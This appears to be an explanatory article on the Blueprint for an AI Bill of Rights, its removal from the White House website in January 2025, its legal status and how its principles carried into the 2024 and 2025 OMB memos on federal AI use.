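# The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its removal from the White House website in January 2025

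## What was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper on how companies and public bodies should treat people when software makes or shapes decisions about them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, published it on 4 October 2022, under President Biden. Its five principles are that automated systems should work safely and not discriminate, and that people should have a say over their data, know when a system is in use and how it affected them, and be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint was not legally binding, but Biden's administration drew on it for binding rules on the government's own use of AI in 2024. Its page was removed from the White House website on the day Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

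### Where it came from

A year before the Blueprint, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021), an opinion piece in the magazine WIRED, announced that OSTP would write such a document. Eric Lander was Biden's science adviser and ran the office; Alondra Nelson was his deputy for science and society. They argued that just as the original Bill of Rights protected Americans from a powerful new government, a second one should protect them from powerful new technologies. They offered a tentative list of rights, which the Blueprint kept. They also suggested enforcement measures that the Blueprint left out: the federal government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect the rights, hold its contractors to them, or adopt new laws to fill gaps.

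OSTP spent the year in between consulting. It held six panel discussions with outside groups such as the Center for American Progress and the Mozilla Foundation, and opened an email address for comments. It also issued a request for information on biometric technologies, which identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. The request drew 130 responses, and two listening sessions on the same subject drew more than 300 people. Staff met with Google, Meta, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Chamber of Commerce, among many others. More than 30 federal agencies, departments and components worked on the project, according to *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022).

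OSTP published the Blueprint under the office's name. Nelson signed the launch post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), with two colleagues, Sorelle Friedler and Fields-Meyer. Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the Blueprint and later wrote its history with the law professor Andrew Selbst. Their paper, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), traces the Blueprint to a decade of work by civil rights groups, journalists and academics on the harms of "big data". By 2019 there were at least 84 sets of AI principles, and more than half included transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. The Blueprint's five principles roughly match those, so they were its least original part. Its writers put their effort into a technical companion of about forty pages on how to carry out the principles.

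### The five principles

OSTP wrote each principle as a promise to "you", the person affected by an automated system. The companion then gives the reasons for each principle, with examples of harm, and lists the practices OSTP expected of anyone who builds or uses such a system.

The principle of safe and effective systems concerns software that endangers people or does not work. OSTP expected developers to test a system before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and to compare it with the existing procedure, including the performance of the people who do the job now. Developers should be prepared not to deploy a system that did badly. The companion's first example is a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed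 and wore staff out with false alarms. The kind of local test OSTP expected could have revealed these problems before hospitals relied on the model for patient care.

Under OSTP's definition, algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated systems contribute to unjustified differences in how people are treated, or to unjustified impacts that disfavor them, on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. The inclusion of impacts resembles the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Software can cause such harm without anyone intending it. In one of OSTP's examples, a widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally have less access to care, so their past care had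 cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated their needs as lower. In another example, a hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

The Blueprint called on organizations to test their systems for disparities between groups before and after deployment. If a deployed system disadvantaged a group, the organization was expected to document the disparity and justify in writing why it would keep using the system. The Blueprint openly went further than the law, calling for protection of underserved communities even where no specific legal protection was clearly established.

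OSTP considered terms of service inadequate to protect people's data privacy. It wanted companies to ask for consent to a specific use, by a specific organization, for a specific time, and to ask again if any of those changed. The most relevant example of harm involved breathing machines for sleep apnea that sent usage data to patients' insurers, which could then refuse to cover the device. The patients did not know that anyone but their doctor was monitoring their use.

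Under the notice and explanation principle, people should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them. The Blueprint gives the example of a lawyer who could not find out why an older client with disabilities had lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. At a court hearing, a witness disclosed that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. OSTP expected organizations to provide the explanation with the decision or soon after it. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, it expected them to use only fully transparent models, whose whole behavior they can explain in advance. Read literally, this would rule out large neural networks in sentencing decisions.

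Human alternatives, consideration and fallback is the most hedged principle. It says people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a human instead "where appropriate", which OSTP left to reasonable expectations in each context. It calls more firmly for human review when a system fails. If a reviewer overrules the system, the organization should enter the new decision throughout the system, reverse the consequences of the old one and guard against a repeat. OSTP cited a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the error herself, the doctors were afraid to override the computer.

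### What it covered, and what force it had

The Blueprint applies to systems that are automated and have the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. It defines an automated system broadly, as any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people, and excludes only "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. A system does not have to use AI to be covered. OSTP reasoned that definitions of AI change with the technology and that simple tools cause the same harm.

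The second half of the test therefore has to narrow the scope. It covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment; and access to things like healthcare, financial services and government benefits. The scope is still broad, with OSTP's examples ranging from predictive policing and tenant screening to smart home devices and electrical grid controls.

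In a legal disclaimer on the second page, OSTP wrote that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint changed no statute or regulation, required no company or agency to comply, and created no right that anyone could enforce in court. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm could still sue under existing credit or civil rights law, but the Blueprint added nothing to the claim.

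OSTP kept the phrase "bill of rights" because Lander and Nelson had used it in their 2021 announcement. The added word "blueprint" signals that the result was more limited than what they had announced. OSTP described the paper as an exercise in envisioning a future, and noted that some of the protections already existed in the Constitution or in statutes and that some of the others would need new laws. Employers noticed the change of wording at once. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) described the document as "a step back from what was originally called for".

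### Criticism in 2022 and 2023

The most obvious complaint about the Blueprint was that it had no legal force. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described federal regulation of the technology as minimal or nonexistent, which gave the complaint some weight. On launch day, Nelson told the audience that the principles "aren't just aspirational" and described the measures that federal agencies were announcing alongside the paper as a down payment. These included work on bias in healthcare algorithms and efforts to make employers disclose certain surveillance of workers.

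In a letter of 3 August 2023, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding government policy through a new executive order (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023). By late September, some officials had already drawn on it voluntarily. A list kept by the research institute Data & Society (2023) included a California order on the state's use of generative AI and a framework for AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The list is good evidence that officials found the text useful, but weaker evidence that it changed what they wrote, since nobody knows what California or the department would have written without it.

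Business groups, by contrast, worried that the nonbinding Blueprint would gain legal force. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, pressed this concern hardest. In February 2023, it filed public-records requests to find out who had helped write the Blueprint, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Business Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (2023). The Chamber later objected in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* that agencies were treating a self-described white paper as policy. When the advocacy groups asked for a binding version, the Chamber told Axios for *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) that the requirements would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without implementation guidance.

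In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also complained that stakeholders had not driven the drafting process and that the only formal request for information had dealt with biometrics. This is partly right. OSTP's appendix lists the Chamber among the groups its staff met, and the Chamber's technology center among the respondents to the biometrics request. But the appendix records no round of public comment on a draft of the Blueprint, the usual way for outsiders to contest particular wording.

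The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to the wording. In its *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage*, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber's technology center argued that the definition of automated systems was broad enough to cover basic computing. The definition was that broad, and OSTP intended it to be. Friedler and Selbst give a good reason for this. The Department of Veterans Affairs assesses patients' health risks with logistic regression, a statistical technique far older than modern AI, and a rule that covered only sophisticated models would miss it. The drawback is that people may be unsure whether the second half of the test applies to them. Others in industry were more supportive. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said in the Chamber of Progress' *Initiative counters discrimination in education, employment, housing, health*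 that the White House was right to focus on data that makes it harder for people to find work, housing or schooling.

The Blueprint gave law enforcement easier terms than everyone else. According to its disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, and notice "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources and methods. For defense and national security, the Blueprint could inform existing policies "where feasible". Yet much of OSTP's own evidence comes from policing. One algorithm kept sending officers back to neighborhoods they already patrolled because it learned from the arrests they made there. Another system put people on a watch list for gun violence with no explanation. OSTP's defense, in the same disclaimer, was that federal agencies remained subject to the courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to earlier policies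 such as Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. At best, that defense works for federal agencies, but city and county forces do most American policing, and a presidential order to federal agencies does not apply to them.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Frank Lucas of Science and James Comer of Oversight, complained to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, that the Blueprint was inconsistent with another federal document, the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write the framework. It is a voluntary guide that helps organizations find and manage the risks of their AI systems, such as inaccuracy, poor security and harmful bias. ExecutiveGov dates the chairmen's letter to 19 January 2023, a week before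 NIST published the framework on 26 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* quotes the letter as saying that the Blueprint "conflicts with the AI Risk Management Framework in numerous instances", including on how to define AI and what makes it trustworthy. A committee spokesperson told FedScoop that the definitions were the main worry.

OSTP replied that the two offices had worked together throughout. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, a speech at the launch of the NIST framework, Nelson (2023) said that OSTP had given extensive input to the framework and that NIST had been "at the table" for the Blueprint, which dealt with one category of risk. According to FedScoop, Prabhakar told the chairmen that both documents had "critical roles" and that both called for protecting intellectual property when outsiders examine a system. The definitions still did not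 match, but this did little practical harm while both documents were voluntary, since a company could follow either one or neither without breaking a rule.

### Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint, and AI quickly became a higher priority for the White House. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. Unlike the Blueprint, which was a white paper, the order was binding on federal agencies. It covered innovation and competition, national security, civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, and it required major agencies to appoint chief AI officers. It also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to federal agencies, to set minimum risk-management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's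 rights or safety, including practices derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. This came close to what the advocacy groups had asked for in August, though it applied only to the government's own systems. OMB issued the rules in March 2024, and they were in force when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

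## What happened to the Blueprint in January 2025?

The Blueprint's page disappeared on 20 January 2025 because the incoming administration replaced the whole White House website, as happens whenever a new president takes office. That evening Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and three days later he signed his own AI order. Neither order mentions the Blueprint, and no known document from his administration withdraws it.

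### 20 to 23 January

Trump became president at noon on 20 January. His staff launched a new White House website during his inaugural address, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House website flushes Biden, 'America Is Back'*. The home page had a video of Trump's return and a list of six priorities, which did not include AI. Links to Biden's pages stopped working. Readers who tried to open Biden's AI order on the new site got an error message, according to Capacity Media's *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development*.

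The next day, the Transparency Coalition's *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025) reported that the Blueprint was gone too: "The Blueprint itself was immediately removed from the White House website yesterday." A copy of this post looks anonymous because it sits at an unbranded address on Squarespace, a website builder, but the same site hosts the Transparency Coalition's *About us* page, which identifies the publisher as a nonprofit that campaigns for openness in AI. Two technology entrepreneurs, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founded the group in Seattle because they were concerned about the lack of oversight of AI training data, according to GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency*. The group admired the Blueprint, so it was not a neutral observer. Still, anyone could have checked the claim online that day, and it fits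 what reporters found elsewhere on the White House site. The post doesn't say when that day the Blueprint was removed, or why.

In the evening, Trump spoke to supporters at the Capital One Arena in Washington and then began signing orders in front of them. An aide said the first rescinded 78 Biden-era actions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs first executive order in front of crowd* (2025) could not yet identify them. By 8:30 pm, Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) had confirmed that the AI order was among them. The Blueprint's page had therefore almost certainly been offline for several hours when Trump revoked the order, so the revocation cannot have caused the page to disappear.

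Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's order is item (ggg) in the list of revocations, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for revoking the AI order in particular.

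Trump gave his reasons on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order and identify any actions that hindered this policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so. He gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

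### Was the page singled out?

The Blueprint's page was on the White House website under Biden but not under Trump. It was "removed" in that sense, but the word is misleading if it suggests that someone singled out the Blueprint for deletion.

Each incoming administration takes over the whitehouse.gov domain, as the National Archives' *Presidential Transitions* explains. The outgoing administration's pages are presidential records, so the National Archives keeps the official files. It also puts a "frozen" copy of the old site online. The handover from Biden to Trump followed the precedent of the Clinton, Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, according to the Biden Library's *Archived Websites*.

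The 2017 transition shows how easily people can misread missing pages. When Trump first took office, links to hundreds or perhaps thousands of official documents broke at noon. The entire OMB section vanished, including routine rules on government computing. Pages on climate change vanished too, which journalists and social media users took as a sign of hostility to the subject. Route Fifty's *WhiteHouse.gov* attributed the breakage mostly to the way the servers handled old addresses. Obama's team had apparently set up many links, such as those to old blog posts, to forward readers to the archive. It could not easily do the same for PDF files, because they were in a general folder that the next administration might also want to use.

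That technical excuse is weaker for the Blueprint. OSTP's PDF was in a folder dated October 2022, which Trump's staff had no need to reuse, so one forwarding rule could have covered every file from that month. Dave Cole, who had worked on the White House website under Obama, told the technology publication GCN, in an article carried by Route Fifty, that the limiting factor in such decisions is never technology but policy and communications goals. The dead links may well reflect a choice not to forward readers from the old site, which is different from choosing to suppress one paper on it.

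Biden's staff made much the same choice in 2021. *Biden and Harris have cleaned house at the White House* (van Vessum, 2021) reports that the number of pages on the White House site fell from about 11,500 to about 250. The company van Vessum works for makes software that monitors websites, and it was tracking the site on inauguration day. Thousands of Trump's statements and presidential actions disappeared without forwarding links, though the new error page pointed readers to the archived sites.

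Trump's first-term AI website, "Artificial Intelligence for the American People", had also been taken down and archived, in January 2021. It is listed in the National Archives' *Archived Presidential White House Websites*. Its removal did not repeal his AI policies. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press article, noted that his 2019 order telling agencies to prioritize AI research was still in force in 2025.

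No evidence has come to light that someone targeted the Blueprint, such as a White House official's instruction naming it, a deletion on a different day from the changeover, the survival of comparable Biden-era OSTP papers on the new site, or an attempt by officials to have the archived copy taken down. The strongest evidence against a targeted deletion is that the page about the US Constitution also returned "Page not found", according to The Hill's *Constitution page on White House website shows 404 error*. Someone may have been glad to see the Blueprint go, but the changeover is enough to explain its removal.

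At agencies whose websites stayed up, by contrast, somebody had to choose which documents to remove. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Labor Department took down particular AI guidance after Trump's orders, as the law firm Cooley recorded in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission later deleted some of its posts about AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites* (2025).

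### Where to find it now

The National Archives hosts the Blueprint as part of its frozen copy of Biden's White House website. The page has a banner warning that it is "historical material" and that some links may not work. The text below the banner is the same as it was on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page, including the five principles, the test for which systems they cover, and links to the practical guidance on each principle. The National Archives does not edit archived sites or repair their broken links.

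On 13 January, a week before the inauguration, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, published an archive of more than 250 federal documents and web pages on AI, surveillance and privacy, including the Blueprint. Julie Lee, who introduced the collection, wrote that there was "no guarantee" such records would remain accessible once Trump's appointees ran the agencies. The Blueprint's page was later removed from its old address but remained available in the official archive. The ACLU's copy is useful for checking that the archived text is unaltered, but less so for reading the whole paper, because its download link still points to the old White House address.

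Other websites also link to the full document. The Transparency Coalition linked to a copy in a 21 January post. East Carolina University's library catalog, which lists the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as the issuing body, gives a permanent government link intended for libraries. OrangeSlices AI's *Biden administration's AI policy docs* shared a reader's list of replacement links for the Blueprint and other Biden papers after many of the originals had disappeared.

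Someone who follows an old link to the Blueprint from a news story or a law review article will get an error page, and may conclude that the document no longer exists. Adam Ziegler of Harvard's Library Innovation Lab told GCN in 2017 that when a citation stops working, readers can no longer check the claim that depended on it, which makes the work look less credible. His remedy was to find the archived copy and correct the address. In their history of the Blueprint, Friedler and Selbst cite OSTP's launch post at its National Archives address and add a second, permanent copy in case that one fails too.

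### Was the Blueprint ever rescinded?

Executive Order 14148 lists each item that Trump revoked, and the Blueprint is not on the list. In a later order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump described the 78 items as "Presidential orders and memoranda". The Blueprint would have been an odd fit because it was a white paper.

A better argument is that Executive Order 14148 reached the Blueprint indirectly. In it, Trump told two advisers to review all federal actions taken under the orders he had revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. One of those orders was Executive Order 13985, Biden's 2021 order on racial equity. The Blueprint's introduction cites it as the order in which Biden told the government to "root out inequity". The Blueprint was therefore arguably an action taken under the equity order, and if so, the advisers had to review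 it.

But OSTP cited the equity order as an example of Biden's commitment to civil rights and did not claim to be acting under it. Friedler and Selbst trace OSTP's work on equity to a letter Biden sent Lander on 15 January 2021, five days before the equity order. Even if the review covered the Blueprint, the advisers would still have had to decide to rescind it, and there is no public record that they did.

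The case that Executive Order 14179 revoked the Blueprint is even weaker. The review that Trump ordered covers only actions "taken pursuant to" Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, a year after OSTP published the Blueprint. The Blueprint therefore cannot have been an action taken under that order. The sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" in the introduction may have caused confusion, but none of the sections that follow revokes anything. They require reviews, revisions and a plan, and the only policy documents that Trump singled out for revision were the two OMB memos. One of them, the 2024 OMB memo, had taken much of its content from the Blueprint, so the order threatened binding rules derived from the Blueprint but not the Blueprint itself.

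The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, came closest to a contemporary assessment of the Blueprint's status. In a note on Executive Order 14148, it wrote that documents such as the Blueprint were "likely no longer operative", but it cited no order or notice withdrawing the Blueprint. This was sensible as a prediction that Trump's officials would not use the Blueprint, but it makes little sense as a statement about the document's legal position, because the Blueprint had never been operative in the way a regulation is.

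Formally, the Blueprint is therefore still the non-binding paper it was in October 2022, though the administration that published it has left office. Trump did not revoke, rescind or repeal it. Friedler and Selbst call Executive Order 14110 "now rescinded" but describe the Blueprint simply as a white paper.

### Reactions

Almost everyone who commented in January and February, even people who had worked on the Blueprint, talked about the revoked order. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of OSTP, called the revocation "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" in a statement her think tank published on 20 January (Center for American Progress, *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). She asked whether it had been too much to expect AI developers to be open about their safety testing, but did not mention the Blueprint. When Trump signed his own order three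 days later, she told O'Brien and Parvini that it seemed "backward looking", since agencies would have to review work that was already helping people.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who also helped develop the Blueprint, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause their adoption of safety measures and to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He said that technology companies had long argued they could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true".

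Advocacy groups also concentrated on the order. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, said that the order had protected families from AI discrimination in housing and patients from unsafe medical tools, and that "with this order gone, these protections disappear". Her claim was too strong, because revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under it, and the 2024 OMB memo stayed in force until April. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, called the loss of the order's safeguards irresponsible, but attributed the revocation to Trump's order of 23 January instead of the one he signed on 20 January.

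A few weeks later, Akselrod and Venzke, two lawyers at the national ACLU, criticized the revocation, the plan to rewrite the OMB memo and the deletion of AI guidance from agency websites. They did not name the Blueprint either. Of the groups that responded to the change of administration, only the Transparency Coalition and the Conference Board wrote about what had happened to it, each in a sentence or two of a piece about the order.

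Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, was much calmer. Biden's order had mainly directed agencies to produce studies and recommendations, and they had finished most of them. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she told the Associated Press (*Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Her argument is persuasive for the published reports, which companies and state governments could go on using, but less so for duties that were supposed to continue. The revocation ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government, and agencies froze their unfinished AI work within days, according to Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation.

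The administration argued that Biden had made it harder for American companies to compete, and that his order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at the signing on 23 January that the aim was for America "to dominate and to lead the world in AI" (Axios, *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders*, 2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, had warned the previous summer that the country would hold itself back with regulation while China pressed ahead. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that most problems in AI required faster innovation, so revoking the order was "a great move".

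Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, thought Biden's order was too long. He declined to say which parts were harmful and said he strongly agreed with some. Givens pointed out that much of the order built on Trump's own first-term orders.

The Blueprint required nothing of anyone, so the complaint about burdens does not apply to it. Trump's other complaint, about ideological bias, fits it better. The 2024 Republican platform had accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and in Executive Order 14179 Trump called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Blueprint asked developers to carry out equity assessments and listed gender identity among the grounds on which algorithms should not discriminate. Officials could easily have cited these passages to denounce it, but neither they nor the supporters quoted in these reports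 mentioned the Blueprint.

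## Which of the five principles survive in the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI?

OMB issued rules for agencies' use of AI in 2024, under Biden, and rewrote them in 2025, under Trump. The principle of safe and effective systems survives almost whole, because agencies must still test their riskiest AI, monitor it and stop using it if it falls short. People can still ask for a human to review a decision, but agencies no longer have to let them opt out of the AI beforehand or tell them when it contributed to a decision against them. Protection from algorithmic discrimination has narrowed to roughly what the law already forbids. Data privacy was always a minor part of the rules.

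### From the Blueprint to the 2024 OMB memo

OMB published a draft memo on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so its staff must have started work before the order. It then took public comments for about a month (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024), a step OSTP appears to have skipped with the Blueprint. OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024.

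Some of the memo's sentences come almost directly from the Blueprint, as Friedler and Selbst show by comparing the two texts. In the Blueprint, OSTP called for "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation system". In the memo, OMB told agencies to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate", "via a fallback and escalation system". OMB added the hedges and limited the requirement to cases where it was practicable. Agencies were now required to comply, however, and one that could not meet the memo's requirements by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or its chief AI officer waived the requirement.

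OMB also took its concerns about civil rights, equal opportunities, and access to essential services from the Blueprint. It could instead have followed the NIST framework, which lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. But OMB set a higher threshold than OSTP had, applying its safeguards only if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas the Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people. The Blueprint also covers programs that only follow rules written by people, which fall outside OMB's definition of AI.

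OMB encouraged agencies to consult the Blueprint for risks that the minimum practices did not address. In the matching passage of its 2025 memo, OMB instead pointed agencies to Trump's 2020 and 2025 orders.

### What OMB kept and cut in 2025

OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. It is about a third shorter than the document it replaced. OMB merged the earlier categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to document that they were following the minimum practices.

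Most of the safety rules survive. Before deploying a high-impact system, agencies must test it, assess its likely effects, and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. An official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, agencies must monitor the system and "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply with the minimum practices.

OMB's 2025 memo loosened some of the details. It omits the 2024 memo's sentence telling agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. It also exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The 2024 memo encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but with strong safeguards and no general exemption.

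The rules on discrimination lost much more. In 2024 agencies had to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and were supposed to check whether it used other data as a stand-in for characteristics such as race or age. They had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. The 2025 OMB memo does not contain the words "equity" or "bias". Agencies must now look for adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law, and adopt "appropriate mitigations".

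Friedler and Selbst concede that some of these changes could be tidying, since merging the two categories made several passages redundant. They still think the narrowing was probably deliberate, and they worry that officials could satisfy such a vague instruction while doing very little. How much protection remains depends on what counts as unlawful, and Trump rejected the theory of disparate impact in a separate 2025 order. Under the 2024 OMB memo, an agency using an algorithm like the Blueprint's healthcare example, which unintentionally underrated Black patients' needs, had to check for that disparity, but it could now argue that it doesn't have to.

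Neither memo focused on privacy. In 2024 OMB expressly set aside privacy problems that arise whether or not software uses AI. According to Friedler and Selbst, some officials believe that the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how agencies handle personal records, is already sufficient. A separate office within OMB handles privacy, which may have discouraged the memo's drafters from addressing it. Both memos do cover systems that significantly affect someone's privacy, and agencies must now document such effects in their impact assessments. But OMB never adopted the Blueprint's demand that organizations seek new consent whenever they change how they use someone's data.

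For notice and explanation, the 2024 OMB memo required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, with plain-language descriptions, and to notify individuals when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. In March 2025 a coalition letter led by the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep both requirements, citing policies from Trump's first term. OMB kept the inventories and dropped the individual notices. The inventories are useful to reporters and auditors, but few people who have just lost a benefit will think to search one. The Blueprint's preference for explainable systems survives in weaker form, in a request that agencies favor models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible".

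The current rules also drop the general requirement to offer people an opt-out. Previously, agencies did not have to offer one for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations, and a chief AI officer could waive the requirement if it would cause the agency undue hardship. The opt-out now remains only in pilots, where people should be able to opt in and out "when possible". Agencies must still give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", when appropriate.

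OMB also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, with the largest cuts in education. The 2024 list included software that detects cheating, influences admissions, monitors students, predicts their progress, recommends discipline or determines eligibility for student aid. The 2025 list has none of these entries. An agency may still have to treat such a system as high-impact, because the general definition includes effects on access to education, and the list still covers federal benefits and loans. But agencies no longer presume that the safeguards apply to tools such as cheating detectors.

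### A refused benefit

Suppose a federal agency refuses a woman's claim for disability payments, and an AI risk score was a principal basis for the decision.

By the Blueprint's standards, she should have known about the system and received an explanation of how the score affected her claim. She should have been able to get a human to reconsider it, and perhaps to deal with a human from the start. If the agency did none of this, she could not enforce the Blueprint against it.

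Under the 2024 OMB memo, an agency had to test an AI system for disparities between groups before relying on it. If AI led the agency to refuse a person's claim, the agency had to tell them so, give them a way to get in touch, and explain any right to appeal. Where practicable, it also had to let them choose a human decision-maker. If the agency used the system only to detect fraud, it did not have to offer that choice but still had to give the notice.

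Under the 2025 OMB memo, the agency must still presume that the system is high-impact, because it helps decide benefit claims. The agency must test and monitor the system and, when appropriate, give her a human review and an appeal. But the memo doesn't require the agency to tell her about the score. She could spend her whole appeal arguing about her medical records when the problem was the software. The lawyer in the Blueprint's Medicaid example was in a similar position until a witness mentioned the algorithm.

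If the agency describes the score as one factor among several, it could say that the score was not a principal basis for its decision about her, and neither memo's minimum practices would apply. The Blueprint's test would still cover her, since the score could meaningfully affect her access to a government benefit.

### Why so much survived

Friedler and Selbst think the continuity between the memos is more notable than the changes. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories, and the rule that agencies must follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst argue that any administration needs memos like these because an order from the president is too general for an official to carry out. OMB also can't write separate rules for every use, since agencies use AI for tasks as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk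 of suicide. The memos set rules specific enough to follow and general enough to cover many uses, so a new administration has good reason to edit them instead of starting again.

Friedler contributed to both the Blueprint and the 2024 OMB memo, so she has an interest in finding that the work lasted. But her comparison of the texts is easy to check, and it is accurate. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also found continuity, but traced the government's early expectations for trustworthy AI to two orders from Trump's first term.

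Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, and neither he nor Biden has rescinded it. It set out nine principles for federal AI, including that systems should be accurate, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable, and it required agencies to inventory their uses of AI. Congress then made some of this harder to undo. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance, with public input, on reducing bias and unintended consequences. OMB had issued no memo by 2022, so Congress repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, directed OMB to draw on the principles in Trump's order, and put the inventories into law. OMB's 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI cites both statutes and Trump's order as consistent with its requirements.

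These laws explain why OMB had to issue a memo, and why it kept the inventories but dropped the individual notices. They explain the details less well. Executive Order 14110 had listed six practices for OMB to derive from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. After Trump revoked the order, OMB kept four of them in some form: public consultation, checks on data quality, monitoring, and human review with remedies. It narrowed the protections against discrimination and reduced notice to the inventories. The memo also keeps a right to appeal, in wording close to the Blueprint's, although none of the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order is specifically about appeals.

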